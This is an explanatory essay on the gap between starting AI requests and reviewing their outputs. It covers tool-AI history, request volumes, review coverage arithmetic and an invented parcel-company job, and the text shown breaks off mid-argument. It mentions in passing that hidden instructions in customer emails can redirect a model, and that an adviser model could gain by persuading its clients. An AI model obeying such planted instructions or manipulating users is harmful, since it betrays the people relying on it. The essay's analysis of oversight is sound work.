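# AI requests that people start and nobody reads: call volume, human review and claims of oversight

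## What is the difference between starting an AI request and reviewing it?

An AI request is one input that a person or a program sends to an AI model, which returns one output. The input can be a typed question, a photographed receipt or the text of a contract. The output is usually text, but it can also be a picture or an instruction for other software to carry out. AI services answer enormous numbers of these requests every day. People type many of them, but software that somebody set up earlier sends many more while nobody is present. Few outputs are read by anyone except the person who asked, and some are not read by anyone.

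Starting an AI request must be distinguished from reviewing the result, because how much a human start shows about oversight depends on what people do afterwards. A system that does nothing until someone asks can seem to be under human control for that reason alone.

### A typed message and a nightly script

A man asks a chat application how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. He is the requester, the person or organisation on whose behalf a request is sent. The company that runs the model and receives his question is the provider. Providers measure and bill usage in tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. His question is about a dozen tokens long, and a two-paragraph reply is perhaps two hundred. The reply appears within seconds, and he reads some or all of it before throwing the rice away.

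Software sends programmatic requests without a person acting at that moment. In March, for example, a developer at a furniture shop wrote a short program that runs at two every morning. It collects the previous day's customer comments and sends each one to a model with the instruction to label it as complaint, praise or other. Four hundred comments make four hundred requests. The program uses the provider's API (application programming interface) instead of a chat window. An API is the channel through which software sends requests to a model and receives the outputs. The labels go into a database and then into a monthly chart. The shop is the requester, even though none of its employees is doing anything when the program runs.

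In both cases, a person starts the requests. Starting a request means causing it to be sent. A person can do this directly, as in the rice example, or through a single act in March that causes requests to be sent every night afterward.

It is harder to tell who started a request when one AI system calls another. An AI agent is software that uses a model to take actions, such as fetching a web page or clicking a button. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's user as "an entity, human or AI, who issues an initial request". In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot sends a request to a second agent with specialised medical knowledge. The chatbot is then the second agent's user. Both requests are made on the person's behalf, so she is the requester of both, but she typed only the first and may never see the reply to the second.

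### Four acts inside "a human in the loop"

People who say that a system has "a human in the loop" may mean that a person starts the request, reads the output, judges whether the output is right and acceptable, or decides what happens as a result. Any of these four acts can happen without the others. The man with the rice does all four in under a minute and has no reason to notice that they are separate. That is probably why people so easily mistake starting a request for controlling it.

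A student who asks for a summary of an article and shuts the laptop before the summary appears has started a request but not reviewed the result. The shop's developer is a clearer example, because his program keeps sending requests after he has left the firm.

A hotel guest can read a model's description of the breakfast room without having started the request or reviewed the output. She did not ask for the description, she cannot tell whether it is accurate because she has not seen the room, and she has already paid.

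Programmers can judge code without reading it. For example, a tester might run automatic checks on code that a model wrote for another team and conclude from three failed checks that the code is faulty, without ever opening it. Somebody else decides whether the code ships.

A supervisor who presses "approve all" on a queue of three hundred machine-written replies to customers, without examining them enough to be able to reject any, has still decided what happens to all of them. This is usually called rubber-stamping.

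Review, in the sense that matters for oversight, means that a person reads an output closely enough to judge it and has the power to stop or change what follows. It includes reading, judging and deciding, but not starting the request. An editor who corrects a machine translation that a colleague ordered has fully reviewed it without starting the request. An oversight claim is a statement that people can notice and correct what a system does wrong. Noticing requires reading and judging, and correcting requires the power to decide, so the claim concerns the same three acts.

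Scales of AI autonomy sometimes mix starting a request with reviewing it. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying AI agents, cites a five-level scale from Interface EU. At the lowest level, "tool mode", every action requires an instruction; at the highest, the system operates with no human oversight. The scale therefore defines its lowest level by who starts an action and its highest by whether anyone oversees it. The furniture shop's script fits neither end well, because it produces each label in response to an instruction but nobody oversees it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article about halting AI agents, instead orders the degrees of autonomy by who decides and when. Its lowest degree is a tool that only proposes an action for a human to approve, and its highest is a system that runs continuously, subject only to a human override.

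### Where the oversight claim comes from

The idea that an AI system is safer if it only answers questions is older than today's chatbots. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that sets out objections to the idea, traces the name "tool AI" to 2011 but says somebody had probably proposed the idea earlier. That year, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell was assessing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He discussed it with one of its supporters, the programmer Jaan Tallinn. In the exchange, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited for publication, Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate the effects of different actions could just report them and leave the acting to people. His model was Google Maps, which shows a route to the user's chosen destination and lets the user add constraints to get another one.

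Tallinn objected that the reporting machine is unstable as a safety measure, because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program that asks for the best next action, carries it out and asks again. Karnofsky granted that such a program would probably be easy to build, though he had earlier written that hooking a car up to Google Maps so that it drives the car would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn also expected rival groups to cut the time their machines spent waiting for the next human interaction. Karnofsky agreed that there would be pressure to do this but thought it irrelevant, since he expected the first group with such a machine to gain a decisive lead.

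The master program does what the furniture shop's script does on a larger scale. The requests and answers are the same, but nobody reads the answers. The following year, a system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post on the subject described giving in to the temptation to remove the reader as routine. He first writes a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible. He added that long experience had taught him how to do this without wrecking things, but that he still got surprises. This is only one man's account of ordinary automation, but Karnofsky's guess was also about ordinary automation.

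Karnofsky's May 2012 post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the usual reference for tool AI, describes a tool and an agent as two programs of two steps each. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, while the agent executes the action. A person may have started either one with the same words. In Karnofsky's argument, the tool is safer because the user has the result "to consider, use and export or discard" before anything is executed. The argument therefore relies on the user being able to inspect the result and refuse it, not on the user having started the request.

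He also assumed that the inspection would be informative, because a tool would show its reasoning openly and have no motive to mislead. Another commenter under the post pointed out that driving directions are easy to check, but the value of a very capable system would lie in large, complicated plans, and people might follow those without understanding why each step was there. Such a user reads the plan and decides whether to follow it, but can't judge whether it is sound.

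Karnofsky thought developers could eventually drop some human review. In a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he considers the worry that a tool might need to gather data, which is itself a kind of action. He answers that the tool can propose what to collect, and that developers can let it skip particular steps of human review once it is clear that those steps work as intended. In the 2011 emails, he also wrote that a powerful tool would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands. He thought it safe with a well-meaning user who let other people put checks on him, so someone besides the requester would have to be involved in oversight.

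In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a broader case for systems that perform tasks on request. He argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent pursuing its own goals. It could be a large collection of services, each with a bounded task. In his standard example, translation, the service takes in text, returns text, and the task is over. He noted that many AI services at the time were already "buried within other services", which means that their requests come from software.

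Drexler describes people's roles more exactly than most writers do. In automated AI research, he distinguishes participation (acting inside the process, which may slow it), guidance (setting objectives and assessing results) and monitoring (observing the process so as to be able to intervene). He considers participation optional, and thinks people can guide and monitor from outside without slowing the process. Setting objectives is a way of starting work, but it starts a whole line of work rather than a single request, and he pairs it with assessing results. His position therefore includes both starting and reviewing, with more emphasis on reviewing.

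Drexler is warier about advice. A system that only answers questions still changes the world through the people who act on its answers, so the line between answering and acting can blur. If developers train an adviser to bring about good outcomes, it gains by persuading clients to follow its plan. Drexler proposes training it for the outcome *on condition that* the client accepts the advice. The expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is, so the adviser then gains nothing from persuasion. This protects the client's judgement at the design stage, before anyone makes a request.

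Drexler expected that people would still choose among the options AI systems suggest for high-level strategy. He thought leaders in a hurry could scan a list of "presumably excellent options" and pick one by instinct. Such a choice involves very little judgment and relies on the presumption that the options are good. Drexler also acknowledged that even effective human oversight is "not enough to avoid enormous problems", because people can get what they think they want and be worse off for it.

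More recent proposals move the inspection further from the requester. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", which would explain observations and answer questions with estimated probabilities and would pursue no goals. A person, or another AI, could ask it to justify each step of an explanation. It could also serve as a guardrail on AI agents, by computing the probability that a proposed action does harm and blocking the action if that probability is too high. People would set the threshold, and the machine would examine each action. On this account, the system's safety depends on how its developers train and check it, not on who typed the question.

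*Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal article, comes closest to claiming that a person controls an AI system's output just by requesting it. It observes that students use language models to write term papers and companies use image generators to make marketing material. In all such uses, it says, the systems function as tools and a human remains "by and large, in full control". It then contrasts these systems with AI agents. But it attributes the control to the systems being tools, not to the request, and a tool in Karnofsky's sense presupposes a user who looks at the result. A student who hands in the term paper unread has not controlled what the model wrote.

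Tools that people start have also become hard to distinguish from agents that start themselves. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) compares seven illustrative systems, partly by what triggers them. One is a chat assistant that can use other software. It "answers when prompted and never otherwise", but the paper still classes it as an agent to which the user has delegated work. Between the prompt and the answer, the assistant may take a consequential step, adjust it, or ask the user first. The user still starts the request, but whether she gets a chance to review that step depends on the assistant.

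### Review coverage

Because outputs can go unreviewed in so many ways, a claim of oversight needs to include review coverage, the share of outputs that receive review. That figure means little unless readers also know who does the reviewing. If an employee of the furniture shop checks 20 of the night's 400 labels and can correct them, coverage by the shop's staff is 5 percent, while coverage by the provider's staff may be zero.

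Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider receives one billion requests a day and that one output in a million is seriously harmful. That makes 1,000 seriously harmful outputs a day. The provider employs fifty reviewers who can each read 200 outputs a day, or 10,000 in total. Real services differ from this example and from one another.

The provider's staff then read 10,000 of 1,000,000,000 outputs, or 0.001 percent. If they pick at random, they can expect to find one seriously harmful output every hundred days, during which the service produces 100,000 of them. An automatic filter that chose what the staff read could improve the odds a great deal, since the staff can read ten times as many outputs as there are harmful ones to find. The result would then depend on how many harmful outputs the filter missed.

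Coverage by requesters could be far higher than coverage by staff on the same day. Suppose that people typed 600 million of the billion requests, read half of the answers closely enough to judge them, and were free to ignore those answers. Coverage by requesters would be 30 percent, thirty thousand times the staff's figure. But a requester who wanted a harmful output will not stop it, however carefully he reads it.

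## How many requests do AI services handle, and how many could people read?

Working out what share of an AI service's outputs people review requires knowing how many outputs it produces. That number is hard to find because providers mostly publish token counts, user numbers and growth rates. Only one figure in the table below is a message count, and it dates from mid-2025.

### The published volumes

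Google's figures come from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. He gave several in May in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026), the keynote of the company's developer conference, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) reproduces a newer one from his October statement on the company's results. Global Times (2026) reports a national total for China from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. The figures for ByteDance, which runs the Doubao chatbot, and for OpenAI's API come second-hand from *Token正在成为AI经济学的新尺度，但我们还不会统计它* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

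The ChatGPT message count comes from *How People Use ChatGPT*, a working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), as summarized in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The latest user count comes from OpenAI, via Bloomberg and the Russian trade publication Sostav (2026).

The daily column is simple arithmetic on the published figure, with 30 days to the month. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

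| Date | Published figure | Per day | What it counts | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | nearly 32 billion tokens a minute | about 46 trillion tokens | traffic through the APIs for Google's own models | Google, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable |
| May 2026 | about 19 billion tokens a minute | about 27 trillion tokens | the same | Pichai |
| May 2026 | over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month | about 107 trillion tokens | everything "across our surfaces" at Google | Pichai |
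| June 2026 | about 500 trillion tokens a day | 500 trillion tokens | AI models in China, exact scope unclear | CAICT, reported by Global Times |
| by August 2026 | 180 trillion tokens a day | 180 trillion tokens | ByteDance's models, exact scope unclear | ByteDance, relayed by 虎嗅网 |
| April 2026 | over 15 billion tokens a minute | about 22 trillion tokens | OpenAI's API | OpenAI, relayed by 虎嗅网 |
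| mid-2025 | over 2.5 billion messages a day | 2.5 billion messages | messages people sent to ChatGPT | Chatterji and colleagues, summarised by United Nations University |
| December 2026 | over 1.2 billion weekly users | none | people who use ChatGPT, not requests | OpenAI, relayed by Sostav |

Google's two totals for May differ almost fourfold, as 虎嗅网 points out. The smaller one covers what customers' software sends to Google's models. The larger one covers Google's "surfaces", a word Pichai did not define, though it presumably includes the Gemini chat app and the AI summaries in Search. This difference alone can cause a fourfold error when one company's narrow count is compared with another's broad one. 虎嗅网 warns, for example, against reading ByteDance's 180 trillion as 36 percent of the Chinese total, because the two counts may not cover the same things.

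The figures also go out of date quickly. Google's API traffic was 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 (Google, 2025), over 10 billion in the fourth (Google's *Q4 earnings call*) and about 22 billion by July 2026 (Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). It then rose 40 percent in the three months to October, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. At that rate, traffic doubles in about six months. The Chinese total has grown even faster, reaching nearly four times its December 2025 level according to Global Times, or five times according to 虎嗅网.

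There is a newer user count for ChatGPT, 1.2 billion, but no newer message count. OpenAI's *From asking to doing*, an August 2026 post, breaks messages down by purpose and ranks countries by messages per head, but doesn't give a total. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had over 700 million weekly users, who each sent about 3.6 messages a day. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send roughly 4.3 billion messages a day.

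That estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布其 AI 模型触达全球超 10 亿活跃用户和 200 万家企业* (2026), a Chinese report on another OpenAI post, people send about 50 percent more messages a day six weeks after signing up. This change in individual use does not prove that the average across all users has risen, but the average would tend to be higher on a service with more established users.

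The table has no row for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. 虎嗅网's comparison of the large American providers with the Chinese ones gives Anthropic's revenue, about $65 billion a year, but no token count.

### Why tokens are not requests

The man who asked how long cooked rice keeps used a little over 200 tokens, counting his question and the reply. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering, might produce thousands more tokens that he never sees, but he would still have made only one request. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which one such model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version.

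A chat model does not retain earlier turns by itself, so the application normally resends the whole conversation with each new message, which raises the token count. Suppose someone asks ten questions of 20 tokens each and gets ten answers of 200 tokens each, which makes 2,200 tokens of new text. The model takes in 20 tokens on the first turn, 240 on the second and 2,000 on the tenth, for a total of 10,100 input tokens over the ten turns. The 2,000 tokens of output bring the total processed to 12,100, or five and a half times the new text. Providers can save some of this work by storing the earlier text, and Pichai did not say whether Google's totals include stored text.

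Agents do even more repeated processing. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) describes how they keep retrieving information, rereading their context, calling tools and processing the results. An agent that carries 50,000 tokens of code through 40 calls processes two million tokens, though its user may have typed only one sentence.

Google's total probably also includes pictures, sound and video, according to The Decoder, which notes that the company gives no breakdown. Pichai did say that people had made more than 50 billion images with one Google model, Nano Banana, by May 2026.

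In an article about an earlier Google total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, The Decoder concludes that token totals mostly measure computing effort and are a weak measure of how much people use a service or what they get out of it. Pichai, by contrast, calls tokens a "great proxy" for the scale of adoption.

The evidence since then is mixed. Between May 2025 and May 2026, Google's monthly total rose about sevenfold, from 480 trillion tokens. Pichai said that daily requests in the Gemini app also rose more than sevenfold in that year, while its monthly users grew from 400 million to 900 million. This suggests that longer reasoning does not explain all of the growth in tokens. But Gemini is only one app, its share of the tokens is unknown, and Pichai did not say how many requests it handled.

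Figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fit the criticism better. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Codex's weekly users had more than tripled since early February, while its weekly tokens had grown fivefold. Tokens per user therefore rose by up to two-thirds. People may be giving Codex more work, Codex may be doing more processing for the same work, or both, and token counts can't distinguish between these causes.

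### From tokens to requests

Converting tokens into requests requires an assumption about the average request's length. Google's 19 billion tokens a minute come to about 27 trillion a day. That is roughly 14 billion requests a day if the average request takes 2,000 tokens, including input, reasoning and output, or 1.4 billion if it takes 20,000. At the October rate, the same assumptions give 23 billion or 2.3 billion requests a day.

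Two thousand tokens are enough for a couple of pages of text and a short answer, and twenty thousand are enough for a long report or one step in the middle of an agent's task. Neither number comes from Google, and the true average could lie outside this range. If coding agents raise the average to 100,000 tokens, the October count drops to about 460 million calls a day.

Assuming 20,000 tokens per request, Google's API alone now handles nearly as many requests per day as people typed into ChatGPT in mid-2025. Some of those API requests come from people typing into apps that other companies have built on Google's model, and others come from scripts and agents.

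By the same conversion, China's 500 trillion tokens a day equal 25 billion requests at 20,000 tokens each, or 250 billion at 2,000. China has about 1.4 billion people, so even the lower figure is about 18 requests a day per person, compared with 3.6 messages a day per weekly ChatGPT user in 2025. People are unlikely to be typing that many requests, so either the average request is much longer than 20,000 tokens or software sends a large part of the traffic, and probably both are true.

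### How long would the reading take?

If someone other than the requester spent 30 seconds reading each ChatGPT message and its answer, the 2.5 billion messages sent each day in mid-2025 would take about 21 million hours to read. That would require 2.6 million people reading for eight hours a day without a break. If each person worked five days a week, covering all seven days would take about 3.6 million people. At the estimate of 4.3 billion messages a day, 4.5 million people would have to read for eight hours each day.

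Thirty seconds is also too short for most reviewing. A common estimate for silent reading in English is 240 words a minute, or 120 words in thirty seconds. A reviewer could not finish the two paragraphs about the rice in that time, and she would also need to read the question and check how long rice keeps.

Reading even 1 percent of the 2.5 billion messages would take 26,000 people. A team of 1,000 could read 960,000 messages a day, or about 0.04 percent. Provider staff who read flagged items reduce this workload by selecting what to read.

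At 3.6 messages a day and 30 seconds per reply, the average ChatGPT user in mid-2025 could read every reply in under two minutes a day. This would not require hiring reviewers, and users also know why they made each request. Typed requests therefore have enough readers if users read their own replies, though users may not look for the things an overseer would.

This no longer works for software traffic. Pichai said that more than 375 Google Cloud customers had each processed over a trillion tokens in the previous twelve months. A customer at exactly one trillion averages 2.7 billion tokens a day, or 137,000 calls at 20,000 tokens each. Spending 30 seconds reading each output would take about 140 full-time readers, or 1,400 if calls averaged 2,000 tokens. A large company could employ 140 readers, but it probably bought the service to avoid employing that many people.

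### Who receives the output?

Whether anyone reads an output depends first on where it goes. A chat application shows it to the person who made the request, who can at least read it. Readership is less certain for Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. They have more than 2.5 billion monthly users, according to Pichai, but many of those users only wanted a list of links. Anyone who scrolls past the summary has received an output they didn't request or read.

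Other outputs go only to software. If the model behind the furniture shop's script labels a furious complaint as praise, the monthly chart is off by one, and nobody looking at it can tell. Agents produce many of these outputs on the way to a result, such as a decision about which file to open, and the user may see only the last one. Google's developers use tools of this kind, and Pichai put their use at more than three trillion tokens a day in May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. At 20,000 tokens a call, that is 150 million calls a day inside one company, and its engineers can hardly be reading more than a small part of them.

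A third party may also read an output, whether or not the requester read it first. In the ChatGPT study, 40 percent of messages asked the model to carry out a task, such as drafting a document, which would be about a billion messages a day. Many of those drafts stay with the requester, but others become emails and reports sent to people who made no request. The recipient of such an email may notice that it is nonsense, but only after it has been sent. An editor or a member of the provider's staff with the power to block the output could stop it earlier, but at these volumes such people see very little of the total.

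Even the researchers who studied ChatGPT's messages did not read them. United Nations University explains that, to protect privacy, AI models removed personal information from over a million conversations and sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers could obtain results only for groups of at least 100 users. The 40 percent is therefore a model's estimate, and automatic classifiers make mistakes, particularly with ambiguous messages or mixed languages. The sample also excludes business and education accounts, users under 18 and people who were not logged in.

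None of these publications gives the share of outputs that anyone reads. Pichai's keynote has figures for tokens, users and growth, but not for the share of outputs read by Google's staff or customers. OpenAI's August post breaks down messages from individual accounts in detail, but includes no figure for how many of those messages or answers its staff read.

Providers could easily produce part of this figure, since they can count the outputs that their own employees open. They know less about whether requesters read the outputs. A chat application can record that an answer appeared on a screen, but not that the person read it. Once an API output reaches a customer's software, the provider usually cannot tell whether it went to a person or a database, and only the customer could count how many outputs people read.

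## Who starts a request when no person is at the keyboard?

In this example, which is invented but made of ordinary parts, a parcel company receives about 200,000 support messages a day. In June, one of its engineers set up a job, which is a program that runs at a fixed time, to sort the messages every night using an AI model. The job calls the model three times for each message: to summarise it, to use the summary to assign it to a queue such as "late parcel" or "refund", and to grade that assignment. Each queue has a standard reply, which the company's software sends in the morning.

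Even when a job runs while the engineer is asleep, people have already decided a good deal about the AI requests it sends. Who decided what depends on the event that triggers each request.

### What sets off a request

A clock starts the parcel company's job, as it does the furniture shop's script. In June the engineer chose the hour, the model, the instructions and where the program finds the messages, but customers wrote the messages later. If his program calls the model by a general name instead of a fixed version number, he also, perhaps without noticing, let the provider decide when to switch to a newer model. The queues may then fill differently one night even though nobody at the company has changed anything.

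He could instead have told the software to send a request whenever an email arrives. The customer would then determine when the request is sent and most of its text, probably without knowing that a model is involved. The engineer would still have made his decision in June, but he would have decided only which events trigger a request. This setup lets strangers cause requests at the company's expense, and a malicious one can hide instructions to the model in the email.

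An event can also come from somebody who is at the keyboard but hasn't asked for anything. Code editors that suggest the next line commonly send a request when the programmer stops typing for a moment. She switched the feature on, perhaps last year, and she ignores many of the suggestions.

For work that can wait, providers offer batch processing. A developer uploads a file in which each line is a complete request with its own identifier. The provider checks the file, queues the requests and runs them when it has spare capacity, usually within a day and at a lower price than for immediate answers. The results may come back in a different order, so the developer's program uses the identifiers to match them to the inputs. Some requests may miss the time limit, and the program can submit those again. A person may choose the inputs and start the upload by hand, for example to have 50,000 product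 descriptions translated, but she chooses them as a file, has probably read only a few of them, and doesn't control when each request runs.

Some requests only repeat earlier ones. If the provider's servers are busy or the connection drops, the company's program waits a second or two and sends the same input again, then waits longer before another attempt. Many of the code libraries that developers use to call a model do this unless the developer turns it off. The programmer who wrote the library may therefore have chosen the number of attempts years ago, and the engineer left it unchanged. If 1 percent of the parcel company's calls fail once, retries add 6,000 requests a night. Sometimes the model finishes but the reply gets lost, so not even the company's software receives the output.

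In a chain, one call's output becomes the next call's input. The parcel company's sorting call works from the summary, which no person wrote or selected. The engineer wrote only the instructions around it. If the summary omits the customer's demand for a refund, the sorting call cannot recover it, and the message goes to the wrong queue even though the sorting instructions were sound.

Chains can also branch. If the engineer adds a rule that every message in the refund queue gets a personal draft reply, the number of calls each night will depend on how many messages the model sorts into that queue, and nobody will have set that number. In AI agents, the model also chooses the next step, so one typed instruction can lead to a long run of calls.

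In the parcel company's last call, a model scores how well the message matches the chosen queue, from 1 to 5. The engineer decided in June what counts as a good match, and that a message scoring below 3 gets a general reply with a phone number. This grading can catch mistakes at a volume no staff could handle. But no person reads the message, so the grading isn't review, and a grading model that makes the same mistakes as the sorting model will let them through. The grading also adds 200,000 outputs a night that somebody would have to check to know whether the scores are reliable.

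In all of these arrangements, a person decided in advance what would trigger a request. Some newer products leave that decision to the model. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, describes agents that run indefinitely, "deciding how and when to act across many sessions". The person who sets up such an agent gives it a purpose and access to certain tools, but doesn't choose when it makes each request and may not be able to predict what will prompt one.

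### One decision and 54 million calls

The job makes three calls for each of 200,000 messages, or 600,000 calls a night. After 90 days that is 54 million calls, not counting retries, and all of them follow from one decision in June. The engineer tested the job on a hundred old messages before switching it on and has not opened an output since.

A colleague of his reads 50 outputs a week, or about 650 in 90 days. That is 0.0012 percent of the total, or one output in 83,000.

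The percentage depends on what the company counts. If her 650 outputs were all queue assignments, each for a different message, she has checked the sorting of 650 out of 18 million messages, or 0.0036 percent. The company could report this figure, which is three times the other one, without anyone reading anything more. It would be a fair figure for sorting, but it wouldn't cover the summaries and grades, which she never opened.

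The share she reads stays about the same as the weeks pass, because her reading and the job's output both grow steadily. But the engineer's hundred test messages, which came from the spring, become a smaller and older part of what the job has handled. If nobody turns the job off, it will have made 219 million calls in a year, with those hundred messages still the only basis for trusting it.

### How much traffic comes from software?

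Jobs of this size exist on real services. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba Cloud, the computing platform of the Chinese company Alibaba. The server logs they used recorded the time and length of each request and the client that sent it. The logs span four months, but the data for any one model cover only a week or a month.

Over two days, 29 of the 2,412 clients using the smallest general-purpose model sent 90 percent of its requests. The model received 767 million requests in a month. If those 29 clients sent the same share all month, they averaged about 800,000 requests a day each, somewhat more than the parcel company's job.

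No one person could type 800,000 requests a day, so software must have sent them. But a client in these logs can be either a single user or an application that passes on what its own users type. A chatbot with 200,000 users who each type four messages a day would send as many requests as a sorting job of that size that nobody watches. The concentration does show that the settings of a few dozen systems governed most of that model's traffic, whether or not people typed the requests.

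The timing of requests can also suggest whether software sent them. Xiang and colleagues measured how unevenly requests arrive by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between them by the average gap. The result is 1 if requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and higher if they come in bursts. Traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty throughout two days of the week they examined and less bursty on others, while traffic to a role-playing model stayed even all day. They think this is partly because people reach the role-playing model through chatbots, whereas the general model's traffic probably includes software that submits many requests at once.

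That explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from a pattern that can mislead. A developer who spaces out a job's requests evenly, perhaps to avoid overloading the service, produces no burst. The daily rhythm in the same logs still points towards people. Requests peaked in the afternoon and fell steeply in the early morning, and the swing was especially large for a model that completes code. If unattended night jobs had dominated, the early mornings would have been busier.

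In twelve hours of the same logs, the researchers identified 188,986 of 1,964,415 requests to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as part of a conversation with several turns, a little under 10 percent. The turns were typically about 100 seconds apart, which is consistent with a person reading an answer and typing a follow-up. The other 90 percent can't all be attributed to software, because many people ask one question and leave, and the researchers warn that their method misses conversations that began or ended outside the twelve hours or whose text the logging system had altered.

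Among the large American providers, Anthropic has published the most direct evidence about what API customers do with a model. Its Economic Index, a series of reports on the use of its Claude models, first covered the API in September 2025. The researchers took a random sample of a million transcripts from August 2025, drawn from customers who made up about half of the company's direct API usage. Each transcript was one prompt with its response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. An automatic classifier sorted the transcripts by how the work was divided between the customer and Claude. In 77 percent, the customer handed Claude a task to carry out, which the report calls automation. Another 12 percent were classed as augmentation, in which someone refined the work with Claude or used it to learn. In Anthropic's own chat application, automation and augmentation were almost equally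 common.

The automation label behind the 77 percent describes how the customer delegates the task, not whether a person is present. In a later edition, Anthropic (2026) gives "translate this document" as an example of automation, and also counts cases in which the user sends the result back with a correction. The label therefore covers a woman who types that instruction into a translation app and waits for the answer, as well as the parcel company's job. Some of the remaining transcripts may involve no people, since one program can send another's draft back for improvement. The share of unattended requests could therefore be higher or lower than 77 percent.

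The 2025 report says API outputs go "directly to end users or downstream systems". The split between readers and software matters more for review than the 77 percent figure, but the report doesn't give it.

The same later edition, from June 2026, adds some evidence that people's habits shape API traffic. The share of requests for personal purposes rises at weekends in the API, as it does in the chat application, though from a lower level. People may be using apps built on Claude more on their days off, or companies may be running fewer jobs, which would raise the personal share even without any extra personal requests. Hourly traffic could help to separate these explanations, because nightly jobs would show up as requests at night, but the edition's hourly charts cover only Anthropic's own chat and office products.

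*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one interface. That is a little less than Google reported for an average day in May 2026. The paper describes a shift during 2025 from models that answer in a single pass to models that reason in several steps. This shift adds tokens without adding requests, so token volumes are a poor guide to unattended traffic.

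Revenue is also a poor measure of how much of Anthropic's business comes from software running without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic charges API customers by the token instead of a flat subscription, but this pay-per-use income also comes from requests that people type. For example, it includes income from a programmer who spends the day in a coding tool connected to the API and from a teenager using another company's chatbot.

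A single company's records can come closer to showing who started a request, because an employer knows which employee set an agent to work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) counts hours instead of requests. By August 2026, the agents that employees direct interactively were logging six hours for every hour an employee worked. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which quotes the study, these agents spend around 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If the six hours include that waiting, the agents are working for only a little over one of them.

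So people at Anthropic return to the keyboard often, at least for this kind of agent, but they still can't keep up with the text. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and they report that employees have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. Anthropic makes the models and uses them more heavily than almost any other employer, so its ratios won't hold for a parcel company. Its staff are also present for much of the work, whereas the engineer's job runs without waiting for anyone.

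### Did the engineer start every call or only the job?

Suppose the parcel company begins to deliver for pharmacies in August. A customer writes that her insulin has not arrived. The job summarises her message correctly, assigns it to the "late parcel" queue and gives the assignment a 5. In the morning the software sends her a tracking link. Every step followed the June instructions, which did not allow for a parcel that somebody needs to stay alive.

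One can say that the engineer started the three calls about the insulin, along with the other 54 million, because none of them would have happened without his decision and he meant the job to handle whatever customers wrote. People likewise say that someone who sets up a standing order at a bank makes each monthly payment, even if she has forgotten about it. On this view, every request has a person behind it, and neither the engineer nor his employer can disown the reply by saying that the computer sent it.

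The engineer knew less about his calls than a bank customer knows about the payments in a standing order. The order fixes the amount and the recipient in advance, so the customer knows what each payment will be. The engineer fixed only a procedure, and people he has never met supplied the content later. He could not have known in June what a customer would write in August, so he started every call only in the sense that he caused it, without knowing what was in it.

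Even as a statement about causes, a sentence that names only the engineer overstates his part in what happened to the insulin message. The person who signed the contract with the pharmacies and the customer who chose the words also contributed, and the provider may have too, by changing the model in July.

Counting starts this way also gives odd totals. Suppose a fault in the retry setting makes the program send every request forty times one night, for a total of 24 million calls. If he starts every call, he acted forty times as often that night as the night before, even though he was asleep on both nights. It makes more sense to say that he set up one job and it had a fault.

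If we say that he started only the job, we hold him responsible for the choices he had. He wrote the list of queues and could have included one that sends urgent cases straight to a member of staff. He could also have set a nightly limit on calls, which would have stopped the runaway retries, and an alarm for messages unlike those he had tested. People can disagree about whether he should have foreseen messages about medicines, but he could have done so in June. Saying that he started only the job also fits what he knew, which was the instructions, the source of the messages and how the model had handled a hundred of them.

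The company remains the requester for every call, even if he started only the job and a clock and a program did the rest. This account can make it seem that nobody is responsible for the individual calls, and the company might claim that no person sent the customer her tracking link. That would be a poor excuse, because someone there could have stopped the job on any of the 90 nights. Whoever was in charge of the job in August is responsible for leaving it running after the pharmacy contract, whether they chose to or just never made a decision.

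The person in charge of the job need not be the engineer. If he leaves the company in September, his June decision will still produce 600,000 calls a night, but he will be unable to read the messages or change the queues. His employer has to put someone in charge who can do both and who knows about the pharmacies.

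## What can the human start of a request prove about oversight?

The parcel company could defend its job by pointing out that it did not start itself. A person set it up, someone could have switched it off on any night, and the model did nothing between one call and the next. The same defence is open to almost any AI service. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

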